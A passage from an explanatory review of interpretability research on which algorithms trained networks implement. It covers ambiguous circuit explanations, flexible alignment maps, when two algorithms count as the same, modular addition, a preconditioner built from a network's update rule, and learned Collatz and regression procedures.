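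Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had a language model write the weights directly. The model could test and revise its networks but could not train them. With Claude Opus 5.5, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks produced a network that solved every one of 2,000 new test problems. For the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the network applies the rule

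$$(a,b)\;\rightarrow\;(|a-b|,\;\min(a,b))$$

The pair $(48,18)$ becomes $(30,18)$, $(12,18)$, $(6,12)$, $(6,6)$, $(0,6)$ and finally $(6,0)$, which gives the answer 6.

Such a network is a precise test case for interventions. If a researcher replaces $(12,18)$ with $(12,20)$ partway through the computation, the output should change from 6 to 4. Mehta and colleagues instead had a language model describe each of their networks in at most 200 words, then asked a fresh session to rebuild the network from the description. All the rebuilt networks for the algorithmic tasks reached full accuracy on new problems. This supports the descriptions, though a rebuilt network could reach the same answers by different steps.

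If a method fails to find the intermediates of a compiled network, its results on trained networks deserve little trust. Success is weaker evidence, because a test that gave the right answer on all 13 of these tasks could still have a failure rate of about 20% on similar networks, at the 95% confidence level. The rate could be higher for trained networks. They may store several copies of a quantity, as Schiffman's networks did after long training with weight decay, so changing one copy leaves the output intact even though the network uses the quantity. The researcher also knows which intermediates to test in a compiled network, but may leave the right one off the list for a trained network, as Kantamneni and colleagues suspect they did for the damped oscillator.

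## When several algorithms fit the same network

Even when the list of candidates is complete, more than one algorithm may pass every test. In the earlier examples, either the measurements were too coarse to distinguish the candidates, as with BFGS and Newton–Schulz iteration, or the candidates were two names for one formula. The ambiguity is more troubling if several different procedures fit a single set of weights that is fully known and exactly tested.

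In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained multilayer perceptrons, stacks of fully connected layers without attention, to compute logic gates. Their main example is XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and the candidate algorithms were formulas built from simpler gates such as AND and OR.

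The team tested two common research strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed. They then interpret each neuron in the circuit by choosing a threshold that divides its activations into 0 and 1, and a logic gate that produces these values from those of the previous layer. In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start from a formula and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They test these neurons with interchange interventions, which replace an intermediate value with the corresponding value from another problem. The score is the share of interventions after which the network and the formula give the same output. The team accepted only perfect scores.

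In the first XOR network, 85 circuits computed the function without error. Together they had 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Using the algorithm-first strategy, the team tried only two formulas and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different placements.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of formula placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the team searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one formula placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

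Harder training tasks reduced the ambiguity but did not remove it. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, but the decline stopped at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. The result shows that ambiguity can occur inside a larger network, but it provides little evidence about wide layers because these layers had only three neurons each.

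### What the explanations disagree about

The team lists some explanations of a second XOR network in full, so readers can see where the large numbers come from. This network had 59 valid circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and one of these circuits had 24 interpretations. The printed thresholds and gates imply that each hidden neuron in that circuit has three levels of activation, so there are two places to draw the line between 0 and 1.

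| Neuron | Inputs from lowest to highest activation | Meaning with the lower threshold | Meaning with the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the first hidden layer | 11; 01 and 10; 00 | Not both inputs are 1 | Neither input is 1 |
| One in the second hidden layer | 01 and 10; 00; 11 | The inputs are equal | Both inputs are 1 |
| The other in the second hidden layer | 11; 00; 01 and 10 | Not both inputs are 1 | The inputs differ |

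Two choices of threshold work in the first hidden layer and three in the second, which makes six combinations. Each combination can be described by four sets of gates that agree on every input. For example, suppose the first layer computes $p$, "not both inputs are 1", and $q$, "neither input is 1". A neuron in the next layer can then be read as "$p$ or $q$" or as a copy of $p$. These gates differ only when $p$ is 0 and $q$ is 1, which is impossible because it would require both inputs to be 1 and neither to be 1.

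Most of the 24 interpretations therefore differ over states that never occur, and the rest differ over where to divide three activation levels into two. If three values were allowed, the description could simply be that each first-layer neuron's activation falls as the number of 1s in the input rises.

The algorithm-first results for the same network shrink in a similar way. Of 56 possible formulas, four passed the test. The first two are

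$$\neg(A\wedge B)\wedge(A\vee B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\neg\big((A\wedge B)\vee\neg(A\vee B)\big)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". By De Morgan's laws these are the same formula with its intermediate values negated, and their placements use the same neurons. The other two formulas form a second pair of this kind, which computes XOR and then needlessly combines the result with $A\vee B$. That leaves one procedure and a longer version of it. A real ambiguity remains about location, since either of two neurons can hold $A\vee B$.

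Interventions also ruled out far more candidates than consistency checks did. With three neurons per hidden layer and no added noise, the average network had 2.7 matching formulas in about ten placements, compared with about 107,000 circuit interpretations. Several algorithms can fit the same network, but the largest counts overstate how many different ones it could be running.

### Alignment maps that fit anything

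Interchange interventions are only as informative as the method for locating a variable in the activations. The example in the previous section used a projection, so the variable had to lie along a fixed direction. More generally, a researcher can choose an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that maps the activations $h$ to new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. To intervene, the researcher computes $\phi(h)$, replaces the coordinates that represent the variable with the donor's, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back into activations.

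Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm that solves a task then passes perfectly in any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input disappears.
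- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The example with $y=wx$ illustrates the proof. Suppose the network computes the ratio $r=x_2/x_1$ and multiplies it by $y_1$, but a researcher claims that the network uses $w$. The original problem has $y_1=6$ and $x_2=5$, and the donor has $w=1$, so the claim predicts an output of $wx_2=5$ after the exchange. The network multiplies 6 by whatever value of $r$ it receives, so it outputs 5 if $r=5/6$.

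An unrestricted map $\phi$ can supply this value. If the layer also carries the inputs along, $\phi$ can encode the entire problem in every coordinate. Exchanging coordinates between two problems then produces a code that no real problem has. Nothing constrains where $\phi^{-1}$ sends that code, so the researcher can choose activations with $r=5/6$. The intervention succeeds, but only because the researcher built the right value into the map in advance. There are enough unused activations to do this because the inputs and exchanges produce only countably many codes.

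The theorem does not directly cover the solvers in the earlier sections, which take real numbers and return a number instead of choosing from a list of answers. However, the experiments suggest that flexible maps can also mislead when the theorem's assumptions don't hold. In one task, a small network received four real-valued vectors and had to decide whether the first two were equal if and only if the last two were. With linear maps, the success rate for two candidate algorithms fell considerably in the third layer. With neural networks as the maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even when the network being explained had random weights.

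A third algorithm, which keeps a copy of the first vector, did not fit in practice and stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to align it.

They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm determines the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose one. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The maps also aligned it, though less accurately, with the two smallest models after training, which never learned the task. The theorem doesn't predict this, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

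One response to these results is to require that a map also work on data not used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and their learned maps failed on sentences with names that were absent from the fitting data. The requirement is a useful safeguard, but the same maps worked on new sentences that reused names from the fitting data, so an ordinary test set would not have exposed the problem.

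In an earlier dispute about linear maps, Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention can change the output through a normally dormant pathway and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that these misleading results may come from how researchers evaluate the method, and that the explanations still predict and control the network. Neither argument justifies using unrestricted maps. A high score is informative only if the researcher limits the maps beforehand and checks that they fail on untrained networks.

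### When two algorithms count as the same

Whether successful candidates are rivals also depends on how much two descriptions can differ and still describe the same algorithm. Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise equivalence relation captures what people ordinarily mean by "the same algorithm".

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, for example, has at least three versions. The network studied by Mehta and colleagues uses repeated subtraction, which takes $(48,18)$ through $(30,18)$ and $(12,18)$. Textbooks usually use division, which takes the same pair through $(18,12)$, $(12,6)$ and $(6,0)$. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple of 18. Since 48 is 6 away from 54, this version reaches 6 in one step and never produces 12.

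People call all three versions the Euclidean algorithm, but a probe for the number 12 could succeed on networks running the first two and fail on a network running the third.

Blass and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to people's different purposes. Suppose one program needs the output of another. The first can store the whole output, which is fast but takes a lot of memory, or recompute each character when needed, which is slower but takes very little. Someone with a small device will regard these as different algorithms, while someone with time and memory to spare may see only an implementation detail. Similarly, the construction of Fu and colleagues never stores the approximate inverse as a matrix. Someone interested in convergence would still call it Newton–Schulz iteration, but someone looking for that matrix would not.

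Even if algorithm A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, A and C may be different algorithms. For example, one can sort exam papers by dividing them into stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the stacks. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack holds them all. Increasing the stack size slightly never seems to change the algorithm, yet mergesort and insertion sort are different algorithms.

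GD++ raises the same difficulty. Its coefficient $\gamma$ is 0 in plain gradient descent and positive in the trained network of von Oswald and colleagues. The positive value improves the conditioning of the problem, which plain gradient descent does not do, but no small increase in $\gamma$ marks the point where one method becomes the other.

*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm more formally, as a set of execution traces. Under this definition, two programs for the identity function on truth values can express the same algorithm even if their code looks different. Applying the definition to a neural network would still require deciding which of its many internal changes belong in the trace.

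### An equivalence test for iterative methods

Equivalence can be defined precisely for a limited class of algorithms. In *An automatic system to detect equivalence between iterative algorithms*, Zhao, Lessard and Udell (2021) consider methods that can learn about a problem only by querying an oracle, for example one that returns the gradient at a chosen point. They call two methods oracle-equivalent if, with suitable starting values, both make the same sequence of queries, regardless of what they store between queries.

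Two published methods illustrate the definition. With $F$ for the gradient, optimistic mirror descent, which researchers have used to train image-generating networks, has the update rule

$$y_{k+1}=y_k-2\eta F(y_k)+\eta F(y_{k-1})$$

The reflected gradient method, proposed for a different class of problems, uses

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta F(2x_k-x_{k-1})$$

The first rule combines two gradients, while the second uses only one but evaluates it at a point beyond the current state. To compare them, write $u_k$ for the gradient that the oracle returns and $y_k$ for the point of the query, so that $y_k=2x_k-x_{k-1}$ in the second method. Apart from the oracle, both methods are linear systems like those in control theory, with $u$ as input and $y$ as output. The transfer function summarises such a system by treating a shift forward by one step as multiplication by a symbol $z$. The first rule becomes

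$$(z-1)\,y=-\eta\left(2-\tfrac1z\right)u$$

and the second becomes

$$(z-1)\,x=-\eta u,\qquad y=\left(2-\tfrac1z\right)x$$

Solving for $y$ gives the same result in both cases:

$$y=-\eta\,\frac{2z-1}{z(z-1)}\,u$$

The factor in front of $u$ is the transfer function. Both methods have the same one, so they are oracle-equivalent for every function $F$. Plain gradient descent has a different transfer function, $-\eta/(z-1)$, so it is a different method.

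To check the calculation numerically, let $F(y)=y$ and $\eta=0.1$, and start both methods at 1, with no earlier gradient in the first and $x_{-1}=1$ in the second. Both query the gradient at 1, 0.8, 0.74 and 0.672. The states of the reflected gradient method are 1, 0.9, 0.82 and 0.746, so its stored numbers differ from the first method's even though the queries are the same.

*Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms* (2025) makes the condition on starting values precise. If two systems have the same transfer function, every starting state of one has a matching starting state of the other that produces the same behaviour.

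Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of equivalence is broad. Equivalent methods share properties such as convergence and stability, but can differ in how much computation they need and how sensitive they are to rounding errors. Some also stop being equivalent when the problem has constraints, because each method then applies the constraint to a different quantity.

For transformers, the definition works best when the researcher can name the oracle. If the oracle is multiplication by $S$, the two descriptions of the eigenvector step are one algorithm, because both multiply the same vectors by $S$. Gradient descent and Newton–Schulz iteration are not oracle-equivalent just because they can produce identical answers after $2^k$ and $k$ steps, respectively. Newton–Schulz iteration falls outside the framework because the term $M_kSM_k$ is not linear in the state. The framework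 also assumes that the rule stays the same at every step, so it could apply to some looped transformers, but not directly to a network with a different step size in each layer.

### The clock and the pizza

In research on modular addition, the number of algorithms that researchers count depends on the definition they use. Early work by Nanda and colleagues found that small transformers use the clock procedure, which adds numbers as angles, like the rotations in Schiffman's networks. On a 12-hour clock, 8 (240 degrees) plus 6 (180 degrees) is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2. To add angles using their coordinates, the network has to multiply the coordinates, as in $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$.

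*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that similar networks often average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210 degrees, and doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, the same result as adding the two angles. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The lines cut the circle into slices, which explains the name "pizza".

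For a candidate answer at angle $\theta$, the clock gives a score of $\cos(\alpha+\beta-\theta)$, while the pizza gives

$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\theta)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.87 for 8 and 6, but zero for 9 and 3, which lie opposite each other. The pizza procedure gives no information about the answer for that second pair. Networks can compensate by representing each number at several angles, since a pair that is opposite in one representation may be close together in another. This fits the finding that networks often run several imperfect copies of the procedure in parallel.

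Only the pizza algorithm's scores depend on how far apart the two numbers are, so the formula can also be used to test which algorithm a network uses. When researchers varied network width and attention strength, the networks switched abruptly between the two algorithms.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later described both as versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine a number modulo 12. The number 8 has remainders $(2,0)$ and 6 has $(0,2)$. Adding these gives $(2,2)$, the remainders of 2, which is $8 + 6$ modulo 12.

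A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the remainders can only be approximate. One group of neurons in a pizza network repeats its response 15 times around the circle, or about once every 3.93 numbers, so a neuron in the group that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Several groups with different spacings together identify the answer. The paper also finds this pattern in clock networks.

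The later description explains what the networks have in common without refuting the earlier one, but it omits the effect of the distance between the two numbers. A researcher can treat clock and pizza as one algorithm when explaining why differently trained networks all solve modular addition, but has to distinguish them to predict which sums produce the weakest scores.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

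Researchers often write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be only one. Méloux and colleagues link this habit to a human preference for a single coherent account, and acknowledge that a sense of understanding may depend on having one. A more direct argument for requiring uniqueness is that if two explanations give different causes for the same output, at least one of them is wrong about the network. On this view, the tests should become stricter until only one explanation remains. For example, researchers could be required to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. It is unclear whether this is achievable, since many questions about circuits are computationally hard and uniqueness may require unrealistically strong assumptions.

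Another position is that a class of equivalent explanations is enough. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are a precedent in physics, since they use different quantities but make the same predictions. For iterative methods, oracle equivalence defines such a class and provides an exact test of membership. A researcher can then report the shared transfer function without deciding which of the equivalent methods the network actually runs. But the researcher still has to choose the equivalence relation, and that choice determines which differences are ignored.

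Pragmatists accept an explanation if it predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it, even if other explanations do so equally well. Wu and colleagues took this position in their reply to Makelov and colleagues. But two explanations can make the same predictions for every case researchers have checked and different predictions for the next one, so pragmatists also have reason to compare the explanations that still fit.

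For numerical algorithms, the second position seems most useful where researchers have extracted an explicit update rule, because the formula is then settled and most of the remaining disagreement is about what to call it. It helps less with the softmax network of Fu and colleagues, where the candidates not yet ruled out include methods that are not equivalent.

### What narrows the candidates

Restricting alignment maps to linear functions rules out the constructions in the proof by Sutter and colleagues, but it assumes that networks store variables along fixed directions. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, whereas an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formalize the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored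 higher than the model itself, so even they may learn part of the task.

The restriction can also rule out a correct algorithm, because the query token in the gradient-descent layer of von Oswald and colleagues encodes $w$ only nonlinearly.

Researchers who prefer the simplest explanation assume that training favours short procedures with few parts. That preference would eliminate the XOR formulas with the redundant step, but it cannot decide between two equally simple placements. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one additional node is a good reason to dismiss an otherwise different explanation. Networks may also contain redundancy, as Schiffman's did, so the simplest explanation may omit parts that the network really has. Researchers could penalise complicated alignment maps instead, but nobody has found a principled way to trade accuracy against complexity.

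For iterative solvers, progress per layer is often more informative, as it was for the network of Fu and colleagues. This argument holds only if there is a limit on how much one layer can compute and if layers correspond to steps, which they do not in the programmable network of Giannou and colleagues. Even when both conditions hold, progress per layer cannot distinguish two methods with similar convergence rates.

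Unusual inputs can distinguish candidate algorithms that give the same results on ordinary ones, as rescaling $S$ does for the eigenvector methods. This works only if the network still runs the same algorithm on those inputs, as the layer studied by von Oswald and colleagues appeared to do. If the network fails outside its training range, every candidate's prediction is wrong and the test favours none of them.

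Researchers can also put the network into states that no input produces. In the second XOR network, they could set the first hidden layer to $p=0$ and $q=1$ and observe the next neuron. A high activation would favour "$p$ or $q$", and a low one would favour a copy of $p$. This would settle which gate describes the neuron in that state, but the two gates would still make identical predictions for every input the network can receive.

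## Learned procedures that match no textbook method

When researchers compare a network with a list of known solvers, one solver always comes closest, even if the network runs none of them. To judge whether that match is good enough, they need a baseline, such as how closely separately trained networks of the same kind match one another. If these networks make similar errors to one another but different errors from every solver on the list, they probably share a procedure that the list leaves out.

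### Errors that the candidates do not explain

Lutz and colleagues made this comparison for their networks that solve linear systems with 15 unknowns. They trained ten networks at each of nine depths, from 1 to 30 layers, and ran gradient descent and conjugate gradients for as many steps as each network had layers. For each number of steps, they gave gradient descent the step size that worked best on a separate set of problems. The results showed the different error patterns mentioned in the first section.

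They then divided the trained networks into two groups, averaged the prediction errors within each group and compared the averages problem by problem. At 30 layers, the two groups' average errors had a correlation of about 0.8 with each other, but below 0.5 with the errors of either solver. Random differences between training runs cannot explain this gap, because if the error shared by all runs were exactly that of gradient descent, gradient descent's errors would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.8}\approx0.89$ with a group average.

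This comparison is limited because it always counts one layer as one step, whereas Fu and colleagues let each solver take whatever number of steps fitted best. Conjugate gradients needs at most 15 steps here, so after 30 steps its errors are mostly rounding errors, and their correlation with the network's errors means little. The comparison also left out Newton–Schulz iteration and GD++. The errors therefore rule out two methods only at one step per layer, and the evidence for what the networks do instead comes from their weights.

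### An update that recombines the equations

Each layer has one softmax attention head and no feedforward network. During training, Lutz and colleagues inserted random rotations into every layer, as they had done with permutations in the classification task. The weight products then came close to

$$W_QW_K^\top\approx\gamma\begin{pmatrix}I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_VW_P\approx\alpha I$$

so two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, describe a layer. Let $G=XX^\top$ be the matrix of inner products between the equations' coefficient vectors, and let $U$ be the random rotation that mixes the equations. The layer computes

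$$K=\mathrm{softmax}(\gamma\,UGU^\top),\qquad C=I+\alpha\,U^\top KU$$

$$X\leftarrow CX,\qquad y\leftarrow Cy$$

Each new equation is the old one plus a combination of all the equations, much like a row operation in Gaussian elimination. Both sides of the system change in the same way, so any $w$ that solves the old system also solves the new one. But $G$ becomes $CGC^\top$, which can have a much smaller condition number.

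For example, the equations $w_1+0.9w_2=2.8$ and $0.9w_1+w_2=2.9$ have the solution $(1,2)$. They are nearly parallel, and $G$ has condition number 361. Suppose that $U$ flips the sign of the second equation, with $\gamma=-1$ and $\alpha=0.9$. Softmax then gives each equation a weight of 0.974 on the other and 0.026 on itself. After the layer has undone the flip, the new equations are

$$0.235w_1+0.045w_2=0.325,\qquad 0.045w_1+0.235w_2=0.515$$

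The solution is still $(1,2)$, but the condition number is now about 2.2. Without the flip, the same coefficients would have raised it from 361 to about 1,300. The improvement therefore depends partly on the random rotations, which are built into the researchers' architecture rather than learned in training.

The same formula explains how the network arrives at its answer. The query row starts with the vector $x_q$ and an answer slot $s$ containing zero. Every layer adds some combination of the equations to this row, with coefficients on the left and right-hand sides in the slot. If $x_{q,\ell}$ and $s_\ell$ are the contents of the row after $\ell$ layers, it follows that

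$$s_\ell-x_{q,\ell}^\top w=-x_q^\top w$$

at every depth. As the layers cancel more of the query vector, $s_\ell$ approaches the negative of the correct answer, and the remaining error is $x_{q,\ell}^\top w$. Cancelling the query is easier when the equations are well conditioned, because no direction is then much weaker than the others.

In the trained 30-layer networks, the median condition number of $G$ fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer, although the training loss measured only the final prediction. The condition number sometimes rose again, particularly near the last layers. A layer usually lowered it when $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ had opposite signs and $|\alpha| < 1$. About 80% of layers met both criteria, and the median such layer lowered the condition number on 95.5% of test problems.

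In the substitution test from the first section, a network with these two-number products matched the original's predictions with $R^2$ above 0.98. Its mean squared error differed from the original's by 0.0064, or 0.6% of the variance of the correct answers. Unlike the probe score defined earlier, this $R^2$ is a squared correlation, so it would be the same if every prediction were too large by the same factor. The simplified network also brought the median condition number below 10, so the two networks match on an internal quantity that can't be seen in the predictions.

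The update is closer to known methods than the comparison with two solvers suggests. If the layer used raw attention scores instead of softmax, the rotations would cancel and leave $C=I+\alpha\gamma G$, which is GD++ with the same coefficient for inputs and targets. GD++ shrinks large eigenvalues when $\alpha\gamma$ is negative, which matches the sign rule in the trained layers. The combination of softmax with random rotations is new, and comparing the networks' errors with those of GD++ would show how much difference it makes.

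### From the network to RAPID

Because $C$ depends only on $G$ and the rotation, the update can run without a query or right-hand sides. Lutz and colleagues started from this update to build RAPID, a program that preconditions any symmetric matrix $A$ with positive eigenvalues. A preconditioner turns a system into an equivalent one with a smaller condition number, so a solver such as conjugate gradients needs fewer steps. RAPID contains no learned weights, and its designers chose most of its details.

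| Component | Trained network | RAPID |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Dense random rotations, inserted by the researchers | Random sign changes followed by a fast Walsh–Hadamard transform |
| Rows to combine | Softmax weights over all rows | One row, chosen by the smallest off-diagonal entry |
| Step size | Learned, mostly close to 1 | Set by a formula, at most about 0.12 for 1,024 unknowns |
| Update of the matrix | $G\leftarrow CGC^\top$ | The same form, with a sparse $C$ |

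The row selection follows from the sign rule. If $\alpha$ is positive and $\gamma$ negative, softmax favours small entries of the mixed matrix, and making $\gamma$ extremely negative would select only the smallest. Lutz and colleagues excluded the diagonal so that each step combines different rows instead of merely rescaling one. To see why small entries help, suppose that every eigenvalue of $A$ is 1 except one, $\lambda$. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of row $j$ to row $i$, and doing the same with the columns, changes that eigenvalue by approximately

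$$\frac{2\alpha\lambda}{\lambda-1}A_{ij}$$

If $A_{ij}$ is negative, $\lambda$ moves towards 1 from either side. Mixing does not change the eigenvalues, but it can produce negative entries where there were none.

RAPID reduced the average condition number of synthetic matrices with 1,024 rows from 10,000 to between 4.8 and 6.1 after 500 steps, across four eigenvalue distributions. The average number of conjugate-gradient iterations fell from between 128 and 373, depending on the distribution, to between 10 and 18. After only ten steps, however, the average condition number rose slightly for one distribution. RAPID also improved all 31 matrices from SuiteSparse, a collection of matrices from practical applications, at every number of steps tested. Their average iteration count fell from 266 to 41.

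These counts exclude the computation needed for preconditioning. A RAPID step takes on the order of $d^2\log d$ operations for a matrix with $d$ rows, compared with $d^2$ for a conjugate-gradient iteration. By a rough count, 500 steps on a matrix with 1,024 rows take more than ten times the arithmetic of a Cholesky factorisation, which would solve the system directly. Lutz and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept and leave a comparison of running times to future work. They suggest that the setup could be worthwhile when many systems share the same matrix.

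The convergence theorem covers a different version of RAPID, with ideal random rotations and row choices restricted to small blocks. This version reaches any fixed condition number in a number of steps nearly proportional to $d$ and logarithmic in the initial condition number. In the experiments, replacing the ideal rotations with the fast transform made almost no difference, but restricting row choices to blocks slowed progress considerably. After 100 steps on one family of matrices, the practical version had reduced the condition number by 43% and the block version by 1%.

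RAPID's performance on these matrices is evidence that the idea is useful, but not that the description of the network is correct. Evidence for the description has to come from the substitution test, which Lutz and colleagues ran before making any of the design changes.

### Collatz models that learn one case at a time

A network may also learn part of a textbook procedure and apply it outside its range. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, studied such networks using the Collatz sequence, which replaces an odd number $n$ with $(3n+1)/2$ and an even one with $n/2$. A "long Collatz step" starts from an odd number, applies the first rule until the result is even, then halves it until it is odd again. Starting from 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, and a single halving gives 13. The two loops run $k=3$ and $k'=1$ times, and the network must output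 13.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers on about 300 million examples each, with starting numbers up to $10^{12}$. The networks differed only in the base they used to read and write numbers, which ranged from 2 to 57. Accuracy varied from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32, but all the networks improved in the same sudden jumps. Each jump occurred when a network learned a new pair of loop lengths. It then solved nearly all inputs with that pair and almost none with pairs it had not learned.

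The size of each jump in accuracy depends on how common the newly learned pair of loop lengths is. A fraction $2^{-(k+k')}$ of odd numbers has loop lengths $k$ and $k'$. A network that predicts correctly only for the pair $(1,1)$ has 25% accuracy, and adding $(2,1)$ raises this to 37.5%. The last binary digits of the input determine both loop lengths, which helps explain why bases divisible by large powers of two work best.

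To see what the networks do with the remaining inputs, Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the correct one. In odd bases, about 70% of these ratios were exact powers of two, which is the result of halving too few times. For example, the base-27 network had learned up to three halvings for inputs with $k=1$. The number 21 goes to 32, which takes five halvings to reach 1, so the pattern predicts that the network stops at 4. When the first loop is too long, the networks usually answer as if $k$ were the largest value they had learned and $k'$ were 1. In even bases, the same pattern appears with small rounding errors. These rules account for 97% of all errors on average, and Charton and Narayanan found them without examining any weights or activations.

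Accuracy alone would have been misleading. The base-24 network was right 99.7% of the time, which suggests that it runs both loops, but it was never right when $k$ was 11 or more. The experiments show in unusual detail what these networks compute and where they fail. Charton and Narayanan call this a full account of the learned algorithms, but outputs cannot establish that, because the same answers could come from repeated steps or from a separate formula for each pair of loop lengths. It is also unclear how networks in odd bases recognise binary endings. Transformers that the team trained directly to convert numbers between bases succeeded almost only when one base was a multiple of the other.

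### Small regression networks that divide

Counting layers can show that gradient descent is unlikely without showing what replaces it. The two-layer regression network from the discussion of step counts is probably too small for the four gradient steps it would need. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, proposed that such networks evaluate the exact formula for a fitted line instead:

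$$\hat y=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}(u-\bar x)$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the examples, $V$ is the variance of the inputs, $C$ is their covariance with the targets, and $u$ is the query. Linear attention can compute the averages, $V$ and $C$ from sums and products, but it cannot divide. Hagiwara's construction leaves the division to normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If $\delta$ is tiny, the vector

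$$(V,\;\delta C,\;-\delta C,\;-V)$$

has mean zero and a standard deviation of almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$. After normalisation, its second entry is $\sqrt2\,\delta\,C/V$, a fixed multiple of the slope.

To test whether trained networks do this, Hagiwara ran each one on 1,000 problems and correlated $1/V$ with the reciprocal of the standard deviation used in the second layer's normalisation. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in only two of ten training runs. The most accurate run had a correlation of 0.51, and a run with a correlation of 0.10 was about as accurate as the one Hagiwara analysed in detail. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* repeated the experiment with a mask that keeps the query out of the averages. Two of ten runs again exceeded 0.9, including the most accurate one.

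These runs therefore probably do not share one method, unlike the networks of Lutz and colleagues. A network could avoid division by approximating $1/V$ with the polynomial $1-(V-1)+(V-1)^2$. The two are close when $V$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, as it usually is with 50 examples from a standard normal distribution. Using this polynomial would give a mean squared error of roughly 0.001, similar to the errors in Hagiwara's first set of runs. Problems with a much larger or smaller $V$ would distinguish the two methods, because only the polynomial fails there.

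In the run that the second study analyzed more closely, the network's outputs fit the formula for $\hat y$ almost perfectly. This is weak evidence that the network implements the construction, because the training targets were the values of that formula and any accurate network would fit it. The network assembled the constant part of the answer from several tokens, whereas the construction reads the whole answer from one.

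### Arithmetic from many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that pretrained language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each favour certain answers, rather than a single procedure that covers all problems. The paper assigns such rules to individual neurons. For example, it classifies one neuron in layer 30 as favouring results from 4 to 6 and results that match the pattern 005.

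Rules of this kind can together single out an answer even if none could alone. If one neuron boosts results from 4 to 6 and another boosts odd results, 5 is the only result that both boost. The model would not need to carry digits or build the answer in steps, so a search for carries or partial results could fail even though the model answers correctly.

The labels simplify what the neurons do. The three number tokens that the neuron in layer 30 raises most are 5, 005 and 05, which fit its label, but the next seven include 948, 891 and 349, which do not. Interventions can test the broader claim, since switching off a neuron that implements one rule should mainly affect sums the rule covers, whereas disabling a shared step such as carrying should affect every sum that needs it.

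### How precise trained solvers are

A network that closely resembles a solver on ordinary problems may still be far less precise. Gradient descent can keep reducing its error until it reaches the limit of the computer's arithmetic, which is a mean squared error of about $10^{-14}$ for the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested how close transformers come to this limit on noiseless systems with 20 equations and five unknowns.

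Up to a point, their transformers improved faster with each added layer than gradient descent did with each step, consistent with the results of Fu and colleagues. The gains then faded, and a network with 64 layers was hardly better than one with 32. The transformers' best mean squared error was about $10^{-8}$, nearly a million times that of gradient descent.

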